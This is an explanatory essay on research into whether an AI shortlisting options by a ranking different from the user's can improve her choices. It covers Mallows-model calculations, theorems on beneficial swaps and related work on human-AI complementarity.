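# Whether people can gain from an AI that has different preferences and makes different mistakes

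## How an adviser's preferences differ from its mistakes

Many AI systems offer people a few options and let them choose. A map app suggests several routes, for example, and a chatbot may write two or three drafts of the same email. How good the person's choice is depends partly on whether the system ranks the options as she would if she saw them clearly. Computer scientists call a mismatch between these rankings misalignment, and designers often try to remove it by personalising the system to each user. But the choice also depends on which mistakes she makes and whether the system happens to prevent them, so she sometimes does better with a system whose ranking differs from her own.

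*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses among three routes, A, B and C. She prefers A to B and B to C, but only A has any value to her, because B makes her late and C makes her even later. One time in ten she mistakenly ranks B above A, though she never confuses either of them with C, so on her own she takes A 90% of the time. A map app then shows her only A and C. Without B, the only route she ever mistook for the best one, she takes A every time. The app ranks C above B, contrary to Alice's own preferences, and she gains from that difference.

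An app that shared her ranking would show her A and B, her top two, and leave her where she started.

| What Alice chooses from | Her chance of taking A |
|---|---|
| All three routes, no app | 90% |
| A and B (an app with her own ranking) | 90% |
| A and C (an app that puts C above B) | 100% |
| B and C (an app that puts A last) | 0% |

Testing whether a difference in preferences helps requires comparing three situations: the person alone, the person with an aligned AI, and the person with a misaligned AI. Comparing the misaligned AI with no AI shows whether its help is worth having. Comparing it with an equally accurate aligned AI shows whether the difference itself does any good. To isolate that difference, Song and colleagues compare algorithms that are identical except for one swapped pair of options.

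### Preference gap and error

Utility is a number for how much an option is worth to a particular person, and her true ranking lists the options from highest utility to lowest. A preference gap is a difference between the true rankings of the person and the AI. Someone makes an error when their judgment differs from their own true ranking or from the facts. Alice's one slip in ten is an error. The app's ranking of C above B is a preference gap if that order follows from its objective, as it might if the app were built to save fuel.

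Saying that an AI has preferences in this sense implies nothing about whether it has an inner life. Song and colleagues treat the ranking and the noise around it as two things a designer can control separately. The designer can change the ranking with a new training objective, and can change how often the output departs from that ranking by adjusting the temperature, the setting that governs how random a generative model's output is.

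The two differences can occur in any combination. Suppose Ben wants a quiet flat but views several on a Sunday, when the main road is calm, so he underestimates the noise.

- A friend who also wants quiet and comes along that Sunday has the same wants and makes the same mistake. Her agreement reassures Ben and tells him nothing.
- A friend who wants quiet but visits on Monday morning has the same wants and different mistakes. She hears the traffic, though she may misread the lease.
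- A friend who cares about sunlight and comes on the Sunday has different wants and the same mistake. She pushes for the bright flat on the main road and has no warning to give.
- A friend who cares about sunlight and visits on Monday has different wants and different mistakes. She may cross out a flat on the main road because it is dark, and so rid Ben of a flat he had wrongly thought quiet.

Most research on combining people with AI looks for gains when the two share a goal but make different mistakes. For example, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people were correct 62.5% of the time and an AI 65.3%, but on different items. Different objectives get less attention, although *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists them, along with different information, as a possible source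 of gain.

Alice could not tell a difference in preferences from a mistake on a single occasion, because an app that put C above B by accident would have helped her just as much. Over many occasions, random errors vary, while a difference in preferences persists. Better data or a lower temperature reduces random errors, but greater accuracy can make the effects of different preferences worse, because a more accurate app follows its own ranking more closely. If that ranking puts A last, Alice is better off with a less accurate app.

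Asking an AI the same question many times can show whether its failures are consistent, but not whether they come from its goals or from mistakes, because mistakes can be consistent too. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to AI models at least 30 times each and split their failures into bias, a steady pull towards a particular wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of failure that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues describe bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but their measure also counts consistent mistakes as bias. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times may simply have the chemistry wrong.

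### Why people misjudge what they prefer

People often choose as if they don't reliably know what they want, so Alice's slip is more than a modelling device. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries for money. The same ten pairs were repeated, well spaced and without warning, and 90% of the students answered at least one pair inconsistently. When the students later saw pairs three times in a row and knew about the repetition, 71% still switched at least once. Hardly anyone switched when one lottery was clearly better. Nearly all the switching was on pairs where neither was, such as a lottery with four equally likely prizes of 38, 38, 38 and 77 tokens and another with prizes of 16, 16, 94 and 94, where each token was worth five cents.

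Agranov and Ortoleva interpret most of this switching as deliberate rather than as error. Twenty-nine percent of the students gave up a token at least once to let a coin decide for them. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had switched during the back-to-back repetitions. Of those 52, 41 said they had switched on purpose, usually to hedge, and none called it a mistake.

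The value of a shortlist depends largely on why Alice sometimes chooses B. If she likes variety, or B suits her better on some days, an app that hides B takes away an option she values. She gains from the shortlist only to the extent that her choices of B are mistakes.

Later experiments favour error as the explanation. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, re-examined the students' data and found a flaw in the design. The lotteries in the hard pairs were close in value and those in the easy pairs were far apart, with no pairs in between, so the labels "hard" and "easy" absorbed the effect of the difference in value. In their own experiments, which included intermediate pairs, people chose less consistently when the two lotteries were closer in value to them, as expected if their judgment is noisy. Some people chose to randomise when explicitly given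 the option, but the mixtures they picked did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. When a coin flip cost money, they took it 4.5% of the time.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran a more direct test with 900 participants. Participants first built a mixture of two lotteries, in whatever proportions they liked, and later divided their weight between that mixture and one of the original lotteries. Anyone who liked the mixture best should have put all the weight on it. Among answers that mixed, fewer than 15% fitted that pattern, while about 75% fitted a noisy preference for one of the two lotteries. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), Agranov and Ortoleva accept changing preferences and mistakes as causes of inconsistency, and add the wish to randomise as another.

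Researchers can also ask people whether they regard a choice as a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many revised those choices, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that results differ, since participants in experiments by Humphrey and Kruse often stood by choices that broke such rules.

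So some inconsistency is error, probably a good deal of it, though nobody has established how much. Preferences are even harder to tell from mistakes in data from outside the laboratory. If people waver mostly between options of nearly equal value, most of their mistakes do them little harm, and an adviser who prevents those mistakes helps them little. A mistake as harmful as Alice's more plausibly comes from missing information, such as roadworks she has not heard about, than from a weak preference, and Song and colleagues suggest imperfect information as a possible cause. The lottery experiments make it credible that people err about their own preferences, but they do not show that people often err when much is at stake.

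### Uplift and complementarity

Whether an AI "helps" depends on the benchmark. Uplift, as Song and colleagues define it, requires every type of user to get more expected utility with the algorithm than alone. Complementarity requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sets this standard for human-AI teams.

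Alice's app can provide uplift without complementarity. Suppose its full ranking is A, C, B. It shows her A and C, and she goes from 90% to 100%, which is uplift. But the app alone would also have chosen A every time, so the pair does no better than the app and there is no complementarity. Now suppose the ranking is C, A, B. The shortlist and Alice's choice are the same, but the app alone would have chosen C, so the same help now counts as both uplift and complementarity.

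Complementarity is also possible without uplift. Suppose an AI that scores 80% alone raises nine-tenths of users from 70% correct to 95%, but lowers the remaining tenth from 70% to 60%. The average with help is 91.5%, which is higher than either the people or the AI score alone, yet one user in ten would have done better to ignore the AI. Total welfare, the average benefit weighted by how common each type of user is, doesn't show these losses either.

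Whether real systems appear to help also depends on the benchmark. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The gain over people alone is an average, so it is a weaker result than uplift, which requires that no type of user be worse off.

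For matters of taste, uplift is usually a more sensible standard than the AI's score alone. Whether a diagnosis is right doesn't depend on who asks, but a film can be good for one viewer and dull for another, so the AI's score has no clear meaning until someone says whose ranking counts.

### Shortlists, reports and delegation

Preference gaps and errors also matter differently depending on what the AI does.

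An AI that makes a shortlist controls which options the person sees, but nothing after that. It can leave out her best option, as the app that shows only B and C does. It can also leave out an option she might have chosen by mistake.

An AI that reports information, such as a forecast or a second opinion, leaves all of a person's options open but changes her view of them. If its preferences differ from hers, the difference can affect what it reports and how far the report leans, and she can try to correct for a lean she knows about. She then has to combine the AI's judgment with her own. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that the combination outperforms both the person and the AI only if at least one of them can spot and correct the other's errors. Under the common rule that the person keeps any answer she and the AI agree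 on, all the gain has to come from cases where they disagree.

An AI that acts for the person chooses the route itself. Campagner and colleagues class this as delegation, because only one party makes the final decision. The person's errors no longer affect the choice, but she also can't catch the AI's. If Alice's app drove the car, an accurate app with her ranking would take A every time, and no app with another ranking could do better. The misaligned shortlist would lose its advantage, because Alice would no longer make a choice in which she could slip.

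### Why a closer match seems bound to help

Song and colleagues grant that, at first glance, one might expect that aligning an adviser's ranking more closely with a person's own would always help her or, at worst, make no difference. The reasoning is that an adviser with a similar ranking suggests options that she ranks highly, and choosing from better options leaves her with something better.

The argument wrongly assumes that better options lead to a better choice. The adviser's ranking can also affect the outcome by changing which mistakes the person can still make. In Alice's case, the routes on the list A and B are individually at least as good as those on the list A and C, but with A and B she can still make the only mix-up she is prone to.

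The premise holds under some conditions. It holds if the person never errs, because a shortlist is then worth exactly as much to her as the best option on it, and an accurate adviser with her ranking will always include her favourite. It also holds when the AI acts for her. Finally, it holds if her chance of choosing wrongly doesn't depend on what is listed with her favourite, because a better runner-up can then only reduce what she loses by a mistake.

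Outside those conditions, the adviser's ranking has two opposing effects. Suppose A is now worth 10 to Alice, B is worth 8 and C is worth nothing. The app that shares her ranking offers A and B, and she takes A nine times in ten and B otherwise, for an average of 9.8. The other app offers A and C, and she gets the full 10 if she never takes C by mistake. But taking C instead of A loses her 10, while taking B loses her only 2, so if she takes C more than 2% of the time, the app that shares her ranking serves her better.

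## Why a shortlist from an algorithm with other preferences can be better

Alice mixed up only two of her three routes, and her map app never made mistakes. Song and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a different ranking can still help when the person may put any option in the wrong place and the algorithm makes mistakes too. Whether it helps depends on which other option appears on the list with the person's best one.

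### The shortlist model

The model has m items, such as routes, films or possible diagnoses, and two parties, a person and an algorithm. Each party has a true ranking of the items but works from a noisy version of it each time. The algorithm produces its noisy ranking and shows the person the top k items without their order. The person then produces her own noisy ranking and must choose from this list, so she takes the listed item she ranked highest. If k is 1, the algorithm in effect decides alone, and if k equals m, the person does.

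*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studied this set-up for two parties with the same true ranking. Its example is a doctor who must find the right label for a medical record, helped by software that narrows the candidates. The doctor has talked to the patient and the software has learned from many records, so they tend to make different mistakes. The model represents this by making their errors independent, so knowing the algorithm's mistake on one occasion doesn't help predict the person's mistake on that occasion. Song and colleagues kept the set-up but let the true rankings differ.

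Their clearest results are for the top-item case, in which only the person's best item has any value to her. Her expected benefit is then her chance of ending up with that item. The items x1 to xm run from best to worst in her true ranking.

### The Mallows model

To calculate anything, the model needs a rule for how likely each noisy ranking is. Both papers mainly use the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957. It counts inversions, which are pairs of items that stand in the wrong order compared with the true ranking. The probability of a noisy ranking π is

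P(π) = e^(−φ · d(π, π₀)) / Z

Here π₀ is the true ranking, d(π, π₀) is the number of inversions, φ is an accuracy parameter greater than zero, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional inversion multiplies the probability by q = e^(−φ). The noisy ranking is nearly always the true one when q is close to 0, and all rankings are about equally likely when q is close to 1.

Three items can be ranked in six ways. For q = 1/2, the weights of the six rankings add up to 21/8, and dividing a ranking's weight by this total gives the ranking's probability.

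| Noisy ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 |

In this model, people confuse neighbours in their ranking more often than items far apart. The chance of ordering two items correctly depends only on how many places separate them. At q = 1/2, it is 0.667 for neighbours, 0.762 for items two places apart and 0.838 for items three apart. This pattern fits what Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found with lotteries of similar value, but it is an assumption of the model, and the advantage of a different ranking depends on it.

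### Three options, step by step

Suppose there are three items, the algorithm lists two of them, and q = 1/2 for both the person and the algorithm. On her own, the person finds x1 whenever her noisy ranking puts it first. Two rankings in the table do so, with probabilities 8/21 and 4/21, so her chance of finding x1 is 12/21, or about 0.571.

Now suppose she chooses from a list of two. If the list is x1 and x2, she takes x1 whenever it is above x2 in her noisy ranking. That happens in three rankings, with a total probability of 8/21 + 4/21 + 2/21 = 14/21, or 0.667. If the list is x1 and x3, the probability that she takes x1 is 8/21 + 4/21 + 4/21 = 16/21, or 0.762. If x1 is not on the list, her chance of choosing it is zero.

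An aligned algorithm has the true ranking x1, x2, x3. It leaves out whichever item its own noisy ranking puts last:

- x3 comes last with probability 8/21 + 4/21 = 4/7, and the list is x1 and x2.
- x2 comes last with probability 4/21 + 2/21 = 2/7, and the list is x1 and x3.
- x1 comes last with probability 2/21 + 1/21 = 1/7, and the list is x2 and x3.

Because the errors are independent, we can multiply the chance of each list by the person's chance of taking x1 from it. Adding these products gives the overall chance that the person takes x1, which is 4/7 × 0.667 + 2/7 × 0.762 = 0.599. The aligned algorithm therefore helps only slightly.

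An algorithm with the true ranking x1, x3, x2 is just as accurate about its own ranking, so the same three probabilities apply with x2 and x3 exchanged. It shows x1 with x3 four times in seven and x1 with x2 two times in seven. The person's chance becomes 4/7 × 0.762 + 2/7 × 0.667 = 0.626, which is higher than with the aligned algorithm.

When the true ranking is x2, x3, x1, by contrast, the algorithm usually leaves x1 out. It shows x1 with x2 with probability 2/7 and x1 with x3 with probability 1/7, so her chance of picking x1 is 2/7 × 0.667 + 1/7 × 0.762 = 0.299. The same method works for the remaining orders.

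| Algorithm's true ranking | Shows x1 with x2 | Shows x1 with x3 | Leaves out x1 | Person's chance of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0.626 |
| x1, x2, x3 (aligned) | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0.599 |
| No algorithm | – | – | – | 0.571 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 0.531 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 0.490 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 0.313 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 0.299 |

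Of the five rankings that differ from the person's, only one leaves her better off than the aligned algorithm does. The other four leave her worse off than having no algorithm. If someone drew the algorithm's ranking at random, her average chance would be 0.476.

The misaligned algorithm helps the person more than the aligned one because it more often removes x2, the item she most often mistakes for the best item, x1. In 147 choices, she would find x1 84 times on average without help. Both algorithms rank x1 first but leave it off the shortlist one time in seven, so she loses 12 of those 84 with either. An algorithm can correct an error only if x1 is second in her noisy ranking and the shortlist omits the item she put first. She puts x2 first and x1 second in 28 of the 147 choices, and x3 first and x1 second in 14. The aligned algorithm omits x2 in two-sevenths of cases and x3 in four-sevenths,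 so it corrects 8 errors of each kind, or 16 in total. The misaligned algorithm omits x2 in four-sevenths of cases and x3 in two-sevenths, so it corrects 16 errors about x2 and 4 about x3, or 20 in total.

### How two wrong rankings can give a right choice

The aligned algorithm gives a smaller gain, but it can still help a person who has the same true ranking and is at least as accurate. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which x1 is the best choice. The algorithm's noisy ranking is x3, x1, x2, and the person's is x2, x1, x3, so neither would choose x1 on their own. Together they do, because the algorithm shortlists x3 and x1, and the person ranks x1 above x3.

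They prove that with two items on the list, equal accuracy and independent Mallows errors, an aligned pair finds the best item, x1, more often than either party alone, however many items there are. The proof compares good events, in which the pair finds x1 and the algorithm alone would have missed it, with bad events, in which the reverse happens. Each good event has exactly one bad counterpart, obtained by swapping x1 with the item the algorithm wrongly put first, in both parties' rankings. The swap removes one inversion from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. With equal accuracy, a bad event is therefore never more likely than its good counterpart, and is sometimes less likely.

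Using a shortlist differs from relying on the wisdom of the crowd, where pooling many people's opinions can give a better answer than asking one person. Song and colleagues point out that crowd methods usually need a large group whose majority opinion is informative, and a way to turn people's reports into a decision. A shortlist can combine the knowledge of just two parties, the algorithm and the person, and the person makes the final choice.

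The algorithm can be less accurate than the person and still help her. In the three-item case, if the person's factor is 1/2, an aligned algorithm improves her choices as long as its own factor is below about 0.61. For the algorithm with the ranking x1, x3, x2, the limit is 2/3, so it can be noisier than an aligned one and still help. Donahue and colleagues found that the person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's. Once the algorithm nearly always lists x1, making it more accurate adds little, while the person can still pick the wrong item from the list.

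With more items, the choice of rival matters much more. Suppose there are ten items, the list still holds two, and both factors are still 1/2. The person alone picks x1 50% of the time. An algorithm with her ranking raises that to 56%, and one that ranks x1 first and the other nine in the reverse of her order raises it to 74%. Both algorithms include x1 on 75% of their lists. With the reversed ranking, she almost always picks x1 when it is listed, because its rival is usually one of her least favourite items.

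### From one swap to the best and worst rankings

Song and colleagues build the general result from a single swap of two items, i and j. Suppose the person truly prefers i. Two algorithms are identical except that one ranks i above j, as she does, and the other swaps them. According to the paper's Lemma 1, the swap makes her less likely to end up with i and at least as likely to end up with every other item. The argument for a third item, r, goes as follows.

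1. She ends up with r only if the list includes r and she ranks r above everything else on it. For each possible list, multiply the chance that the algorithm shows it by the chance that she picks r from it, and then add up the products.
2. Lists that contain both i and j, or neither, are equally likely under the two algorithms, so they make no difference.
3. The remaining lists form pairs that are identical except that one has i where the other has j. The algorithm that ranks i higher shows the list with i more often. The swap exchanges the two probabilities, so the other algorithm shows the list with j more often, by the same margin.
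4. The person picks r more easily from the list with j, because j is a weaker rival and she is less likely to put it above r by mistake. Showing that list more often therefore raises her chance of r.

After the swap, item i appears less often and j more often, so she takes i less often and j more often.

In the three-item case, i is x2, j is x3 and r is x1. The swap moves 2/7 of the probability from the list with x2 to the list with x3, where her chance of finding x1 is 2/21 higher. This raises her overall chance of finding x1 by 2/7 × 2/21, or about 0.027, from 0.599 to 0.626.

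Theorem 1 weights these probabilities by the items' values. If i and j are both worthless to the person, the swap moves some of her choices from a worthless item to the others, some of which have value, so she gains. If i is her most valuable item, the swap moves choices from it to less valuable ones, so she loses.

Theorem 2 follows by repeating such swaps in the top-item case. Whatever ranking the algorithm starts with, moving x1 to the top helps the person. Among the other items, which have no value to her, every swap that puts an item she ranks lower above one she ranks higher also helps. When no helpful swap is left, the ranking is x1, xm, ..., x2, with her favourite first and everything else in reverse order. Making the opposite swaps leads to the worst ranking, x2, ..., xm, x1. If several items tie for best and the rest have no value, the best algorithm puts all the valuable items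 first and the others in reverse order.

Theorem 1 does not rank every pair of algorithms. Changing the order x1, x2, x3 to x3, x1, x2 requires a helpful swap of x2 and x3, then a harmful swap of x1 and x3. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger. At q = 1/2 the harm is larger, since the person's chance falls from 0.599 to 0.531.

The proofs work without the exact Mallows formula, as long as errors are independent, putting a correctly ordered pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, and the items' names do not affect the noise. The strict gain also requires that the person find some worthless items harder to reject than others, such as a wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one, or a route that looks as quick as the best one but has roadworks on it.

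The gain in the pure top-item case disappears if people's mistakes depend only on the items' values. In the Plackett–Luce model, for example, a person effectively adds random noise to each item's value and sorts the results. If x2 and x3 are both worth nothing to her, she is equally likely to mistake either for x1, so swapping them in the algorithm's ranking makes no difference. A designer who wants to use Theorem 2 therefore has to know which options people confuse with the best one, as well as which options they value. Items of intermediate value make this harder, because the runner-up that people easily confuse with the best item may then be worth having.

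### Copying a ranking and serving a goal

One can object that "aligned" is used narrowly here, to mean that the algorithm's ranking matches the person's at every position. In the top-item case, x2 and x3 are both worth nothing to her, so an algorithm that reverses them still matches her on everything she cares about. An assistant that could predict her mistakes, and whose only goal was for her to end up with x1, would put x3 beside it.

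Research on AI alignment has long distinguished copying someone's preferences from serving them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that observes a person's morning behaviour and learns that she wants coffee. The robot should help her get coffee, not want coffee for itself. In the paper's model, the person and the robot play a cooperative game in which both receive her payoff, but only she knows at the start what that payoff depends on. In this sense, an aligned assistant may rank the options in any order that leads to a good outcome for her.

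An assistant that has exactly the person's payoffs may also have reason to show her less information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies such assistants in situations where neither party sees everything. One result concerns a person who errs more often when the options look closer in value. If full information makes her decision harder, the assistant may do better to withhold some of it.

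Suppose one of a traveler's two routes is always faster, by ten minutes on half of all days and by one minute on the rest, and her odds of choosing it are e to the power of the difference she sees, in minutes. If she sees each day's figure, she takes the slower route 27% of the time on the one-minute days. If she sees only the average difference of five and a half minutes, she takes it 0.4% of the time on all days. Emmons and colleagues call this kind of withholding interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones.

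The closest match to the shortlist model is work on prediction sets. Software narrows down the possible labels for an image or a case, and an expert picks one. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) assume in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that software and expert share the goal of finding the correct label. The usual method, conformal prediction, ranks the labels by likelihood and includes every label above a cut-off.

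They give an example where this fails. Three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert never confuses the second label with the third, but when the first is correct she can only guess among the labels she sees. The best list leaves out the first label, even though it is the most likely. She is then right whenever the second or third label is correct, which is 60% of the time. The best list that conformal prediction can produce contains all three labels, and with it she is right 49% of the time. The software in this example has the same goal as the expert and is not required to show exactly two labels, yet the best list still departs from the order of likelihood.

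Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, so De Toni and colleagues built a simple procedure that adds labels one at a time according to how much each should improve the expert's accuracy. They tested it on simulated experts. In one comparison, conformal lists included both the correct label and the label most often mistaken for it two to three times as often as the procedure's lists did, even though the procedure's lists were longer overall. Another test used an expert simulated from the mistakes real people had made when labelling a set of images. On the most distorted images, this expert was right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conformal method and 87.4% with the new procedure. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a shortlist, and avoiding confusable pairs added 1.4 percentage points. In artificial tasks with ten labels and very noisy experts, it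 added up to about five percentage points. The procedure also had the exact model of the simulated expert's errors, which no real system would have.

Given these examples, Theorem 2 shows only that an algorithm can sometimes serve a person better by not reproducing her ranking, not that an AI with other goals serves her better than one that shares hers. An assistant with her goal and the same information could produce any list that the misaligned algorithm produces, so it never has to do worse. The theorem is a warning for designers who take alignment to mean matching a user's ranking, but it is no reason to give an AI goals other than the user's interests.

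However, the assistant must know which item is best as well as share the person's goal. In the earlier example with three items and a factor of 1/2 for the person, an assistant might share her goal but have only a noisy reading of her ranking, also with a factor of 1/2. If it shows the top two items of its reading, she finds x1 with probability 0.599, as with the aligned algorithm. If it instead shows its first and third items to make her choice easier, the probability falls to 0.517. Its second item is quite often x1, so dropping that item leaves x1 out twice as often as dropping the third.

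Showing the first and third items is better only if the assistant's factor is below 1/8, which means that its first item is x1 about 88% of the time. An assistant that reliable would do even better by recommending its first item alone, if the person would accept a single recommendation. At a factor of 1/2, a well-meaning assistant with this reading should show its top two items, which gives 0.599. The misaligned algorithm reaches 0.626 because its errors are centered on a different ranking. It identifies x1 as well as the assistant does and usually places x3, rather than x2, beside it. The assistant could match that only with different information, such as the misaligned algorithm's output.

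"Aligned" can also mean agreeing with a person's judgment on a given occasion, mistakes included. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, use it this way for cases in which the person feels confident. In their model, she follows her own judgment in those cases. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's advice with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with her. An AI that contradicts her when she feels sure therefore has less influence when she needs help. They prove that a single AI generally cannot be best at both agreeing with her and correcting her, since improving one can worsen the other. An earlier paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), likewise argued for training an AI on the team's results, even if this makes the AI itself slightly less accurate.

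Amin and colleagues propose two AI models, one trained to agree and one to correct, with a rule for switching between them. In tests on a simulated user built from data on real people's accuracy and confidence, this method raised the team's accuracy by up to 9% compared with an AI trained only for its own accuracy.

The shortlist model leaves out this drawback of disagreement because the person has to choose from the list she gets, whereas real users can close the app. Someone who keeps seeing her favourite route beside one she considers absurd may decide the app is no good and go back to choosing among all the routes herself, making the mistakes that the list would have prevented.

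## How far preferences can differ before help turns into harm

In the top-item case, hiding the person's second choice does her no harm, because she values only her favourite. But a second-best route or film is usually worth something. If the algorithm leaves it off the list, she makes fewer mistakes, but each one leaves her with something worse. Whether she gains overall depends on how much her second choice is worth to her and how often she errs.

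### When the second-best item has value

The three-item example shows the trade-off. The person and the algorithm both have a factor of 1/2 per inversion, and the algorithm lists two items. She ends up with the following, on average, in 147 choices.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 84 | 42 | 21 |
| Aligned algorithm (x1, x2, x3) | 88 | 42 | 17 |
| Misaligned algorithm (x1, x3, x2) | 92 | 28 | 27 |

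The aligned algorithm replaces four choices of x3 with choices of x1, so it helps whatever x2 is worth. The misaligned one gives her four more x1s and 14 fewer x2s than the aligned one does, and eight more x1s and 14 fewer x2s than she would get with no algorithm. If x3 is worth nothing, the two algorithms are equally good when x2 is worth 4/14, or 2/7, as much as x1, and the misaligned one stops helping when x2 is worth 8/14, or 4/7, as much as x1.

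Suppose a person uses an app to choose a route, and the best route saves her 21 minutes compared with the slowest. If the second-best route saves less than 6 minutes, she does best with the misaligned app. If it saves between 6 and 12 minutes, the misaligned app still helps, but the aligned app helps more. Above 12 minutes, she is better off with no app than with the misaligned one.

The general formula follows from the cost of a rival, meaning the item listed beside x1. That cost is the value she loses by taking the rival instead of x1, multiplied by her chance of taking it. The two algorithms leave x1 off the list equally often, so they differ only in how often they show each rival. Write q for the person's factor and v1 and v2 for the values of x1 and x2, with x3 worth nothing. Then

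cost of x2 = (v1 − v2) · q / (1 + q)

cost of x3 = v1 · q²(2 + q) / ((1 + q)(1 + q + q²))

The misaligned algorithm does better than the aligned one when x3 is the cheaper rival, which simplifies to

v2 / v1 < (1 − q) / (1 + q + q²)

The right-hand side is the share of her mistakes that disappear when x3 replaces x2 as the alternative to x1. At q = 1/2, she picks the wrong item 7 times in 21 when choosing between x1 and x2, and 5 times in 21 when choosing between x1 and x3, so 2/7 of her mistakes disappear. The algorithm's accuracy is not in the formula. It affects how much she gains or loses from the difference in preferences, but not whether she gains or loses.

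Whether the misaligned algorithm is better than no algorithm does depend on its accuracy. If it is as accurate as she is, it helps as long as v2/v1 is below 1/(1 + q + q²), which is also her chance of finding x1 on her own.

| Person's factor q | Misaligned beats aligned if v2/v1 is below | Misaligned beats no algorithm if v2/v1 is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
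| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

A very accurate person sometimes confuses x1 with x2 but almost never with x3, so the misaligned list removes nearly all her mistakes. But she makes so few that she gains little. At q = 0.01, her chance of finding x1 is less than one percentage point higher with the misaligned algorithm than with the aligned one, even if x2 is worthless. A very noisy person mistakes x3 for x1 almost as often as x2, so replacing x2 with x3 mainly makes her mistakes worse.

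Song and colleagues suggest that designers should focus less on alignment when people know their own preferences less well. The table only partly supports this advice. Someone who never errs gains nothing from a misaligned list, which fits the advice, but someone who errs very often needs an aligned list unless her second choice is nearly worthless.

### Conditions for any number of items

For longer rankings, Song and colleagues return to two algorithms that each list two items and whose rankings differ by one swap. The aligned algorithm ranks xi above xj, as the person does, and the misaligned one ranks xj above xi.

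Their Lemma 2 gives a condition under which the swap is sure to harm her. In its published form, the condition is

v1 − vi ≤ Δ · q^Δ / (1 − q^Δ), where Δ = j − i

This cannot be right as it stands. The left-hand side is an amount of value and the right-hand side is a pure number, so the answer would change if she counted in cents instead of dollars. The condition also contradicts the three-item example. With q = 1/2 and values of 1, 0.1 and 0, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 1, so swapping x2 and x3 should harm her. But x2 is worth less than 2/7 of x1, so the swap helps. The steps of the proof lead to a different condition:

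v1 − vi ≤ (vi − vj) · q^(j−i) / (1 − q^(j−i))

Song and colleagues probably intend the Δ that multiplies the fraction to be a gap in value rather than in rank. With that correction, if there are three items and x3 is worthless, the lemma guarantees harm when v2/v1 is at least 1 − q, which is 1/2 when q = 1/2. The exact limit at that q is 2/7, so the corrected lemma is true but misses the harmful cases between 2/7 and 1/2.

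Lemma 3 gives a condition for the swap to help. Let ψr be how much more often the aligned algorithm lists xr with xi than with xj. The swap should help if some item xs that she ranks above xi satisfies

vs / vi ≥ (Σ ψr) / (Σ' ψr · q^(j−r+1)) · 1 / (1 − q^(j−i+1))

where Σ adds up all items other than xi and xj, and Σ' adds up only x1 to xs. Roughly, she must have a favourite worth many times as much as xi, the algorithm must list it often, and she must be fairly accurate.

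Song and colleagues illustrate the lemma with four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 and a person with φ = 1, or q of about 0.37. The algorithms list two of their top three items, most often the top two. Since x1 is worth 50 times as much as x2 and the right-hand side of the lemma's inequality is below 32, swapping x2 and x3 helps. The lemma is very cautious here, because directly comparing the losses from the two rivals shows that the swap would still help if x2 were worth 42.

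The lemma fails for a very noisy person. With q = 0.9 and three items worth 20, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is about 7, so the swap should help. But replacing x2 with x3 in a list of x1 and x2 lowers her average from 11.0 to 10.9. The lemma is safe to use only for people of at least moderate accuracy, and Song and colleagues also describe it this way in words.

They summarise their results in a table, which in simplified form looks like this.

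| Items the algorithm swaps | Fairly or highly accurate person | Very noisy person |
|---|---|---|
| Her best item and a lower one | Harm | Harm |
| Two items nearly as good as the best | Harm | Harm |
| Two items below the top, far apart in her ranking | Gain | Harm |
| Two items at the bottom | Gain | Gain |

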